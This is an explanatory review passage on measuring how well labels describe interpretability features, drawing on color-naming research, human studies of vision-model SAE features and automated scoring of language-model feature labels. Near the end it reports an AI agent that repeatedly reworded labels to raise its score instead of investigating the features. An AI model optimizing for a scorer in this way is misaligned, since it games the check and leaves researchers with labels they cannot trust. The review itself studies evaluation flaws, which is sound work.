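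In a Japanese study, *Experimental Investigation into the Continuous Pattern of the Relationship Between Color Focality*, Fang and Matsui (2017) gave Heider's test to 22 people. They scored each color's focality by the share of people who would apply the same basic term to it, a measure close to name agreement. People remembered colors at the two ends of the scale best and those in the middle worst, and focality had no linear relationship with memory. A color's difference from its neighbors in the array predicted accuracy better, accounting for 35% of the variation, compared with 23% for the U-shaped pattern.

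Fang and Matsui suggest that the pattern comes from how precise the descriptions are. A typical orange needs only the word "orange", and a color on the border between two categories can be described by naming both. Colors between the typical ones and the borders need modifiers, as in "bright orange" or "dark brown", and these descriptions fit many chips. This is plausible, since 16 of the 22 participants said they started from a basic color term and adjusted it. But Fang and Matsui did not test whether anyone could find the colors from such descriptions. Lucy and Shweder had noticed a related problem with English modifiers. One student would often call a chip "light" when another called it "dark".

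Experiments that make words harder to use give better evidence than correlations, which cannot show that words cause better memory. Winawer and Witthoft (2020), in *Effects of Color Terms on Color Perception and Cognition*, review studies in which people did a color task while reading a list of words aloud. This can reduce people's usual advantage in telling apart colors with different names. The review also explains that remembering "green" should help someone choose between a green and a blue, but not between two greens, where the word may even make the choice harder.

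### Measuring what a name leaves open

Communication accuracy requires a second group of people to act as listeners. Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, estimate something similar from naming data alone. They imagine a listener who hears a name and has to work out which chip the speaker meant. The listener may ask yes-or-no questions about any set of chips, such as "Is it one of these ten?" Expected surprisal is roughly the number of questions that an ideal listener would need, in bits:

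S(c) = Σ P(w|c) log₂(1/P(c|w))

The sum runs over all the names w that people give to chip c. P(w|c) is the probability that a speaker who sees chip c will say w. P(c|w) is the probability that the speaker meant c, given that the listener heard w. If all chips are equally likely to come up, which Gibson and colleagues assume, Bayes' theorem gives

P(c|w) = P(w|c) / (sum of P(w|c′) over all chips c′)

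The H statistic uses only P(w|c), so it depends on how people name a single chip, while S also depends on how they name every other chip.

Two examples with model features show how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose an SAE has four features that are equally likely to be the target, and every annotator labels all four "legal text". Each feature has only one name, so H is 0, which looks like perfect agreement. But someone who reads "legal text" has a one in four chance of identifying the right feature:

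S = 1 × log₂(1/(1/4)) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

Now suppose that half of the annotators label a feature "typos" and the other half label it "spelling errors", and that nobody uses either label for anything else. H is 1 bit because the annotators are evenly split. But either label identifies the feature with certainty, so P(c|w) is 1 for both:

S = 0.5 × log₂ 1 + 0.5 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits

The feature for typos is better labeled than the four legal features for anyone who needs to know which feature a label refers to, even though the legal features would look better labeled if we judged by agreement alone.

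Most real cases will fall somewhere between these. Suppose all annotators label feature A "contracts", while half label feature B "contracts" and half label it "leases". A reader who sees "contracts" should give A a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. S is then log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, for A and 0.5 × log₂ 3 + 0.5 × log₂ 1, or about 0.79 bits, for B. A's label is ambiguous even though everyone agrees on it, because half of the annotators also use it for B.

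Gibson and colleagues applied the measure to 80 color chips. Without a name, a listener would face log₂ 80, or 6.32 bits, of uncertainty. Names reduced this to an average of 3.80 bits for English speakers in the United States, about the same as a choice among 14 equally likely chips. For speakers of Tsimane', a language of the Bolivian Amazon, the average was 4.88 bits, or about 29 chips. In both languages, and in the 110 others from an earlier survey, reds and yellows had lower surprisal than blues and greens. Focal colors, the best examples of each color, had low surprisal for red and yellow but not for blue and green.

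The results were also fairly stable when the naming rules changed. Gibson and colleagues let one group use any names they liked and limited another to the most common terms. The first group used more names, but the average surprisal was very similar. This would be expected if many of the extra names were synonyms, which raise H but leave S unchanged.

Surprisal is calculated for an ideal listener who knows how everyone uses every name, which is a bigger problem for feature labels than for color names. If each annotator writes a free-text label, few labels will appear twice, and any label that appears only once will seem to identify its feature perfectly. A label such as "miscellaneous text, type 7" would get a perfect score of 0 as long as nobody used it for another feature, even though no reader could use it to find the right one. Grouping labels of similar meaning would help, but the score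 would then depend on the grouping, as it does for name agreement.

Real listeners also differ from ideal ones, as Brown and Lindsey (2023) found in *The color communication game*. English and Somali speakers named 30 colors, then tried to find the same colors from other people's names. A simulation predicted how well each pair would do by assuming that listeners would guess at random when they heard a term they had not used themselves. People did better than predicted, with Somali pairs doing 1.9 times as well. English speakers used 19 different terms for a group of teal colors, and their partners still chose suitable colors. The naming data had underestimated how well people communicate because people understand many more words than they use.

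When people had to find colors from their own names, however, they did worse than the simulation predicted, probably because they no longer remembered exactly which colors they had called "green". When the English speakers played again, knowing that the names would serve as clues, they used more terms, and more specific ones. This raised the number of colors they identified from their own names by about 30%, but the number they identified from a partner's names by only about 16%.

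Listeners also tended to pick the most typical example of the name they heard. Brown and Lindsey suggest that someone who hears "blue" reasons that the speaker would have said "navy" for a dark blue. Surprisal doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if listeners were equally likely to choose any chips that speakers call "blue" equally often. A plain word can therefore help human listeners more when the target is typical than when it is unusual.

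### Labels and their alternatives

Applying the color-chip findings to model features is an inference, but the main lesson should carry over because it concerns what any description has to do. A label is good or bad only relative to the alternatives. If the four legal features in the earlier example belong to an SAE with 16,384 features, and no others share the label "legal text", the label reduces the uncertainty about which feature is meant from 14 bits to 2. That is very informative for someone who wants to know roughly what the feature does, but useless for someone who has to choose one of the four to switch off.

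Researchers who test labels should therefore report which distractors they used. A scorer given the label "legal text" will do well at picking out passages that activate a legal feature if the distractors are random passages, but may do no better than chance if the distractors activate a neighboring legal feature. Without a description of the distractors, an accuracy score is as hard to interpret as Heider's memory scores were.

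Researchers could adapt Lucy and Shweder's matching test to check whether a scorer's failure is due to the label. They would give a judge several passages on which the feature is active and ask which of several other sets of passages comes from the same feature. If the judge can't tell, the features may be too similar for the test or the samples too small, and a scorer's failure is weak evidence against the label. If the judge succeeds but a scorer with only the label fails, the label is probably missing something visible in the examples.

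The results for "pink" also suggest that explainers should get examples from the features a label has to rule out. An explainer that gets only one feature's top-activating examples is like the students who described a chip without seeing the array. If three other features also respond to legal text, nothing in its input shows that "legal text" is too broad a label and "indemnity clauses in contracts" would be better. Adding examples from the most similar features would show this, but it would also make the labels longer.

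Confusability may be the easiest of these measures to adapt. Researchers could count how many features each label fits, which would flag vague labels without a separate test for every pair of features. They would need to repeat the count whenever the set of features changed. If a larger SAE had eight features for legal text instead of four, and annotators gave all eight the same label, that label's surprisal would rise from 2 bits to 3, even if the original four features had not changed.

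## How well people can name and locate features in vision models

People can take in nine pictures much faster than nine passages of text, so it is easier to test whether they understand a vision model's features than a language model's. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe features of six vision models in words and to point to them in new images. They designed these tasks to avoid a flaw they had found in earlier tests, in which people only had to choose between two images.

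### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice test. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of the network GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new images and chose the one that would also activate the unit strongly. They were right 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible, they were right 82% of the time.

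Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not explain how the participants did it. Three participants said in interviews that the images that did not activate the unit had been important to their decisions, which may help explain their success.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same test to compare nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. People scored about 80% and did no better on large modern models than on GoogLeNet. Scores fell sharply for two of the models when the test used new images with slightly less extreme activations. People apparently knew what activated a unit most strongly but had a limited grasp of its general behavior.

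Colin and colleagues suspected that people could also pass the test by elimination. Suppose the least activating images show corn, and so does one of the two new images. A participant can then choose the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. To check this, they replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both reliably above chance.

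Raw scores are a poor way to rank models because elimination helps more with some models than with others. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's control score, which left 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and concluded that the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on how the scores are corrected. ResNet-50 gained 23 of the 40 points available above its control score, and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4. Both shares are about 57%, so it is safer to conclude that the test cannot separate the two models.

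### Pointing and describing

The new study used no contrasting images. It also tested SAE features instead of single units, partly because of an earlier finding. In an experiment with 481 participants, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) found that people recognized patterns more easily in features from a learned dictionary than in single neurons.

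All six models are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them together. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised models, meaning they learned from images labeled by category. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, are foundation models, which developers train for a wide range of uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

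The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each model. They then took one image from each of 559 broad classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and selected the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of that image. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model. The results therefore describe features that help a model recognize objects, and may not hold for the SAE's other features.

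For each feature, participants saw nine strongly activating images, a heatmap for each showing where the feature was active, and a synthetic image. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Another group wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After excluding people who failed attention checks or similar tests, Colin and colleagues analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants, all native English speakers.

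To score a click, they compared it with a heatmap of the new image. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the one clicked, and let m be the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. Suppose someone clicks on a pixel hotter than 90% of the image. If the heat is spread evenly around its average, half the pixels are cooler than average (m = 0.5) and the click scores 0.9. If a few very hot pixels raise the average so that 80% of pixels are cooler than it (m = 0.8), the same click scores 0.75.

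Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but this is a convention. Random clicks would average 0.5 when m is 0.5 but 0.35 when m is 0.8. People also don't click at random. Someone who doesn't understand a feature will probably click on the main object, which is often a good guess for features chosen because they help to recognize objects. Repeating the click task with uninformative examples, as in the control for the forced-choice test, would show how well such guesses score.

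The researchers scored descriptions in two ways:

- Plausibility measures how well a description fits the feature's activating images. They cut out the area around the hottest point in each of the nine images and used a version of CLIP to turn both the cutouts and the description into lists of numbers. The score is the average similarity between the description and the cutouts. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description of some other feature would get about 0.19.
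- Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, according to a language model that represents the meaning of sentences. Unlike the H statistic, it gives partial credit for descriptions that are close but not the same.

### Supervised and foundation models

The table shows each model's median scores and mean confidence, with click scores multiplied by 100. The last two columns show how accurately each model classifies ImageNet photographs and how often it matches people's broad judgments of similarity. Both columns come from a shorter paper on the click task, Colin, Oliver and Serre's *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

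| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | Accuracy (%) | Broad similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
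| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0 | 40.8 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The smaller ViT-S did about as well as CLIP and DINOv3 in the click task. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-S fell below both, while ViT-B stayed first. The main finding therefore rests on comparing one supervised model, ViT-B, with four foundation models of its size. ViT-B may also have had an advantage, because it learned from category labels that people had chosen, and the tested features help to classify photographs into such categories.

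In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT, with mixed results. They used one model to caption each part of an image, and a language model to infer a label for a feature from the captions. The language model then used the label to predict where the feature would be active in other images. They tried three kinds of SAE on three sets of images, and the ViT scored below DINOv2 on this prediction test in eight of the nine combinations. But the ViT came first in all nine on another measure, which reflects how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another.

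Neither result refutes the human data. Chiaburu and colleagues note that captions lose visual detail, so a low score may be due to the captioner. Their check with people had 16 participants and covered only two features, for branches and water. Still, the order of the models depends on what researchers measure.

### What six models can show

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that could explain why people understood some models better than others. They found no significant correlation between any of the three scores and performance on three visual tasks. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the click score was −0.48. They concluded that a model's capability is a poor predictor of whether people can interpret its features.

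Six models are too few to establish that, because a correlation of −0.48 among six models is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.93 and 0.54. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel) also found that better classifiers had less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5 across 835 models. It automated the forced-choice test by replacing people with a measure of how similar images look. However, it tested units instead of SAE features, and its test still used contrasting images, so elimination may have affected its scores too.

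The two DINO models are better evidence that capable models need not be hard to interpret. They have almost the same accuracy, but people scored nearly nine points higher on DINOv3 in the click task. Colin and colleagues point out that DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, meaning features that are active in a small part of an image. They measured locality from the heatmaps with the formula

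H = (√n − A/B)/(√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, A is the sum of their values, and B is the square root of the sum of their squared values. (This H is unrelated to the H statistic for names.) In an image of four pixels, H is 0 if all four are equally hot, about 0.59 if two are equally hot and the others are cold, and 1 if only one is hot.

Average locality correlated with clicks (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). It makes sense that a feature active on a dog's ear is easier to understand than one active across most of the scene. Part of the correlation may come from the method, though. Participants saw the same kind of heatmap that the researchers used to measure locality and score the clicks. The cutouts for plausibility were also centered on the hottest point, so they probably captured local features better than diffuse ones. In the forced-choice data, Zimmermann,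 Klein and Brendel had found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it.

The other strong correlation was with broad judgments of similarity. People saw three pictures of different kinds of things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, and chose the odd one out. Models that made the same choices as people more often also had higher click scores, with a correlation of 0.84. For a second set of broad judgments, the correlation was 0.71, which was not significant. Finer judgments, such as how similar two butterfly species look, did not predict click scores. But on one of the two tests of these judgments, all six models scored between 83.5% and 87.8%, which left little variation to compare with click scores.

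The paper reports rank correlations with click scores of −0.48 for accuracy and 0.84 for broad similarity, but the scores in the table produce those values only with the ordinary (Pearson) formula. Ranking the models instead gives about −0.75 and 0.77, so accuracy predicts click scores almost as well as broad similarity does, though in the opposite direction. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and neither does. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models make it hard to separate properties that vary together. Showing which of those properties matters would take many more models.

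### Finding a feature without being able to describe it

The click task requires no words, so it can reveal features that people recognize but cannot name. Colin and colleagues give examples of individual features that people located well but described poorly, and of others that they described well but could not locate. These examples don't show how often either mismatch occurs. Across whole models, click scores and plausibility had a correlation of 0.84.

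A feature that people can locate but not describe resembles a picture for which someone answers "I know the object but not its name". This comparison is an inference, and clicking in the right place doesn't prove that someone recognizes the feature. A click on a dog's head could be correct for a feature that responds to heads, ears, fur or eyes. It shows that the person has some idea of where the feature is active, but that idea may be too vague to distinguish the feature from similar ones.

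### Confidence without accuracy

People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement and the second-lowest for plausibility. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30), and average confidence varied little, from 3.38 to 3.68. Confidence was clearly a poor guide to which model people understood best, but this isn't enough to conclude that DINOv2 is especially misleading.

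One possible explanation is that an obvious subject in the images distracts people from the feature itself. If all nine images show dogs on grass and the feature responds to the grass, people may be tempted to answer "dogs". The heatmaps should prevent this mistake, but they help less when the feature's activity is spread across the image.

Confidence ratings are still worth collecting. Colin and colleagues take low confidence with low agreement to mean that a feature is ambiguous, and high confidence with low plausibility to mean that people have misunderstood it. Annotators who confidently misunderstand a feature have no reason to answer "don't know".

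### When another model judges the descriptions

The plausibility score depends on CLIP, which learned from pictures and the text that came with them. CLIP will probably do well with things that captions often mention, such as dogs or wheels. But if a feature responds to a particular curve or kind of shading that captions rarely mention, a person could describe it accurately and still get a low score. A low score can therefore mean that people cannot describe the feature, or that CLIP cannot recognize a good description of it. This ambiguity is a particular problem for studying features without ready names.

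The agreement score has a similar weakness, because its language model also compares only the text. "A dog's ear" and "a dog's nose" may count as similar because both are about dogs, although they would label different features.

Colin and colleagues checked the plausibility scores with six other models trained on images and text. Individual scores correlated with the originals at about 0.7 to 0.9. Among the five models of the same size, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last, but the order of the other three was less consistent. With BLIP as the scorer, CLIP dropped from first to third among the four foundation models. Because all the scorers were trained on images and text, they may make the same errors.

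The researchers acknowledge that such a scorer cannot show directly whether a description captures a feature. They used the same scorer for all six vision models to keep its biases constant, but a constant bias can still favor some models. If the scorer does best with things that captions mention, a model with many features for those things will benefit most.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing features with concepts that people have already annotated, so the test only covers concepts on the list. Researchers could also measure communication accuracy directly, by asking new people to use only a feature's description to pick out its images from those of similar features. That would catch descriptions like "furry animal", which can fit every cutout but also apply to dozens of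 other features.

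## How labels of language-model features are scored automatically

Researchers already test the labels of language-model features this way, usually with another language model as the scorer. Scoring methods differ in the format of the question and the choice of distractors.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a method called simulation. They used GPT-4 to label and score individual neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps. The researchers ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, along with the activation at each token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. Then GPT-4, now seeing only this explanation, predicted the neuron's activation at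 each token of some test passages. The score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions s, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

Suppose a passage has four tokens with activations of 0, 0, 6 and 10, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10 and 10. The correlation is 0.94. Predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 5 would give the same correlation, because correlation does not depend on scale.

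The targets in this test are the active tokens, and the distractors are the other tokens in the test passages. Most neurons are rarely active, so random text would contain few targets. The standard test therefore mixed five strongly activating passages with five random ones.

Bills and colleagues also proposed a more direct check, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running:

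ablation score = 1 − A/B

A is the average change in the model's output after this replacement, and B is the average change after replacing every activation with the neuron's mean. A score of 1 means that using the predictions left the output unchanged. This check takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation.

Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published under the same title, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht mention one layer where the average was 0.147. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a short label may not exist for them. The summary also notes that even a good score doesn't show what a neuron does for the model. A neuron that is active on periods may be preparing the model to capitalize the next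 word, or it may be counting sentences, and the label "periods" would score equally well in both cases.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation became impractical once researchers had SAEs with hundreds of thousands of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced simulation with simpler yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that an SAE feature is off almost all the time, so knowing when it is on matters more than knowing exactly how strongly.

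In detection, the scorer reads a label and five short passages in random order and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. For example, if the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, the scorer should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject a passage about coaches with "about" and "men" marked.

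Paulo and colleagues usually tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. They took ten activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. Random guessing scores about 50%. In one set of tests, the median detection score was about 75%, compared with 51% for labels that belonged to other features or were otherwise random.

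They also tried an even cheaper method, embedding scoring. A small model turns the label and the passages into lists of numbers, and the score reflects how often passages that activate the feature are more similar to the label than other passages are. The table compares the four methods. The costs for the first three are based on using Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, as the scorer. The last column shows how well each score matched people's ratings of how well 81 labels fit particular passages.

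| Method | What the scorer does | Distractors | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation of every token | Other tokens in the test passages | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks out the activating passages | Random passages | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Picks out the correctly marked passages | Passages with the wrong tokens marked | $676 | 0.69 |
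| Embedding | Ranks passages by similarity to the label | Random passages | $50 | 0.32 |

The same label can get very different scores on different tasks. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one feature as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". This label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could match a marked "is" to the description. It scored 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb. Another label, for web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which required the scorer to predict which part of the address activated the feature.

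### Why a broad label can score well

Suppose a feature is active on Spanish legal text, which makes up 0.1% of all passages, and its label is "Spanish text". The label fits every passage that activates the feature, but it also fits 5% of the rest. When activating and other passages are equally common in a test, as in detection, the score is the balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages that the label fits + share of other passages that it does not fit)

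The score is ½ × (100% + 95%) = 97.5% against random passages, but ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50% against other Spanish passages, the same as guessing.

Neither number measures how often the feature is active when the label fits. Of a million passages, 1,000 activate the feature. The label fits all of these and 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950 more. The label's precision, the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, is therefore 1,000/50,950, or about 2%. The label is still informative, because the feature is about twenty times as likely to be active on Spanish text as on text in general. But someone who expects the feature to be active on a given Spanish passage, such as a recipe, will nearly always be wrong.

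The test also favors broad labels over narrow ones. Suppose another explainer writes "Spanish rental contracts", which fits 40% of the activating passages and none of the non-activating ones. Its precision is perfect, but its balanced accuracy is only ½ × (40% + 100%) = 70%. A researcher who keeps the higher-scoring label will choose "Spanish text".

More random passages would not solve the problem. If a feature is active in 0.1% of passages and its label also fits 0.1% of the other passages, the label is wrong about half the time it applies. But there is about a 90% chance that 100 random passages will include none of these mistakes, so the label will often get the same perfect score as one that is always right.

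Harder distractors help only if the label wrongly describes them too. For a feature that responds to Spanish legal text, English and French contracts are closer distractors than random text, but the label "Spanish text" would still score 100% against them. Only non-legal Spanish text would reveal that the label should include "legal". This is the same confusability problem that made "pink" a poor description in the color experiments.

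### What stricter tests find

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neuron labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

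On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the text that fit its label (precision), and the label covered 50% of the text on which the neuron was active (recall). For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and a neuron for color words did not respond to "magenta".

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2% in the Spanish example, which depends on how common each kind of passage is in ordinary text. Huang and colleagues instead tested a list of words for each label. They also counted any activation above zero, although Bills and colleagues had written the labels from the strongest activations. The low recall therefore partly reflects weak activity that the labels were not meant to cover, but the low precision is harder to explain.

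The precision and recall results, combined into one measure, had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. Every label in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and within that range a score of 0.95 is little reason to prefer a label to one that scored 0.85. Simulation scores may still separate good labels from bad ones, even if they don't rank the best ones correctly.

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with an imaginary neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the simulation test would show the error only if one of its five random passages contained "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of drawing at least one is about 0.5%.

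Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found the same weakness in labels for SAE features, which tended to be too broad and to miss that some features respond to several things. They replaced random distractors with sentences similar to the activating ones, which exposed biases in existing methods. They also changed the explainer to write each label in separate components, so that it can cover more than one meaning, and then refine the label step by step.

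Labels can also be too narrow, usually because the explainer was given only the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "buffer" but also on "buff" and "Buffy". From the top examples, the explainer produced a label about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. From examples of all strengths, it produced a label that included the other words and scored 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the label from the top examples scored higher, at 0.89, while the broader sample led to a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Broader sampling helps on average, but researchers would do better to generate a label each way for each feature and test both on the same passages.

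Narrow labels also appear in work on other languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Its labels tended to have higher precision than recall because they were based on top-activating examples from one or a few languages and missed weaker activations in other languages.

### Features of random networks

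A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random parameters. They then labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

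The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a label that names the word is correct. The overlap therefore does not prove that the scores are meaningless.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Heap and colleagues took the trained model and gave each word new random input values every time it occurred, which left nothing consistent to label, and scores fell to near chance. Fuzzing can therefore show whether a label fits a feature, but not whether the feature came from training or was already present in the text.

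To see what kinds of features the SAEs had found, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used the same entropy formula as for the H statistic, with tokens in place of names, so a feature that responds to a single token scores 0. This entropy rose in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if features there are more abstract, but stayed low in random networks. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, but it revealed a difference between trained and random networks that the label scores did not.

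Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, but randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They scored each label on 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

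However, the encoder could still learn in this version, and it determines when a feature is active, which is what the label describes. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues also tested an untrained SAE, and its median detection score was 0.54. Label scores therefore do fall when the activation patterns are random. The 0.88 result shows that a good score is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

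### When careful labels score badly

Low scores can mislead too. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 labels produced with Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input to features that are easier to explain by their effect on the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

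Interpretability researchers then wrote their own labels after testing a feature on new sentences and observing the effects of strengthening or weakening it. On 27 features, the human labels averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. The human label, which also included "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activated the feature, scored 59%.

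Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer had trouble applying labels with so many qualifications. The embedding scores fit this explanation, because the embedding test doesn't require a scorer to follow a rule, and the two sets of labels scored almost equally on it (86% and 88%). But the researchers judged the human labels to be better using their own criteria and manual checks, so some of those labels may have been wrong.

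They also built an AI agent that could test its own hypotheses. It used these tools less than they had hoped and spent much of its effort rewording labels to gain a few points. On one feature, it made 45 attempts in a row to improve its score by 2% without investigating further. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a label and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both the agent and Delphi. Optimizing labels for a score may favor those that best suit the scorer.

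A 2026 forum post, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, reports a more discouraging result. Its author labeled 40 features from an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 3 27B, first using each feature's five strongest examples and then using texts from a natural language autoencoder, a model trained to put activations into words. The test passages were the examples ranked 6th to 15th, and the distractors were passages that activate other features. Both methods scored near chance on detection and fuzzing. On an embedding test, about 40% of labels were less similar to the activating passages than to the distractors.

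In one case that went wrong, the feature's three strongest examples were about selling products on the website Redbubble, so one label mentioned Redbubble and the other mentioned online shops. But the seventh example was a note about software fixes, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. The author concludes that five top examples were too few to represent the weaker ones.

That probably isn't the whole explanation. Korznikov and colleagues also wrote labels from top examples, tested them on weaker ones, and got an average of 0.90. They used 15 examples instead of five, but examples ranked 6th to 15th should still be among a feature's strongest. The features in the forum test may have been unusually hard to label, or the procedure may have had a fault. Scoring a few labels known to be good, such as one for a feature that responds to a single word, would have helped distinguish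 these possibilities, but the post reports no such check.

Its more useful contribution is a way to sort features before labeling them. It builds on a distinction from Anthropic's research between input, output and more abstract features, and splits the abstract ones in two:

- Input features respond to particular tokens, such as "Dallas", and the pattern is visible at or just before the point where the feature is most active.
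- Output features promote what comes next. One feature is active just before the name of a capital, so its label is "say a capital".
- Cross features show a pattern only when someone reads the text on both sides, as with a feature for passages about US states.
- Obscure features show no pattern that a reader can identify.

The author proposes sorting features automatically by taking the text just before or just after the peak in each top example, turning each piece of text into a list of numbers, and averaging the similarity of all pairs. High similarity before the peak suggests an input feature, and high similarity after it suggests an output feature. If both are low, the same calculation for the text on both sides separates cross features from obscure ones. A cheap model could then label input and output features, a stronger one could label cross features, and people could look at the rest.

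The author has not tested this scheme. It would probably misclassify some features, because such similarity measures tend to reflect topic more than grammar. A feature for opening brackets in all kinds of text might count as obscure, even though two words can name it.

### The case for automatic scores, and how to improve them

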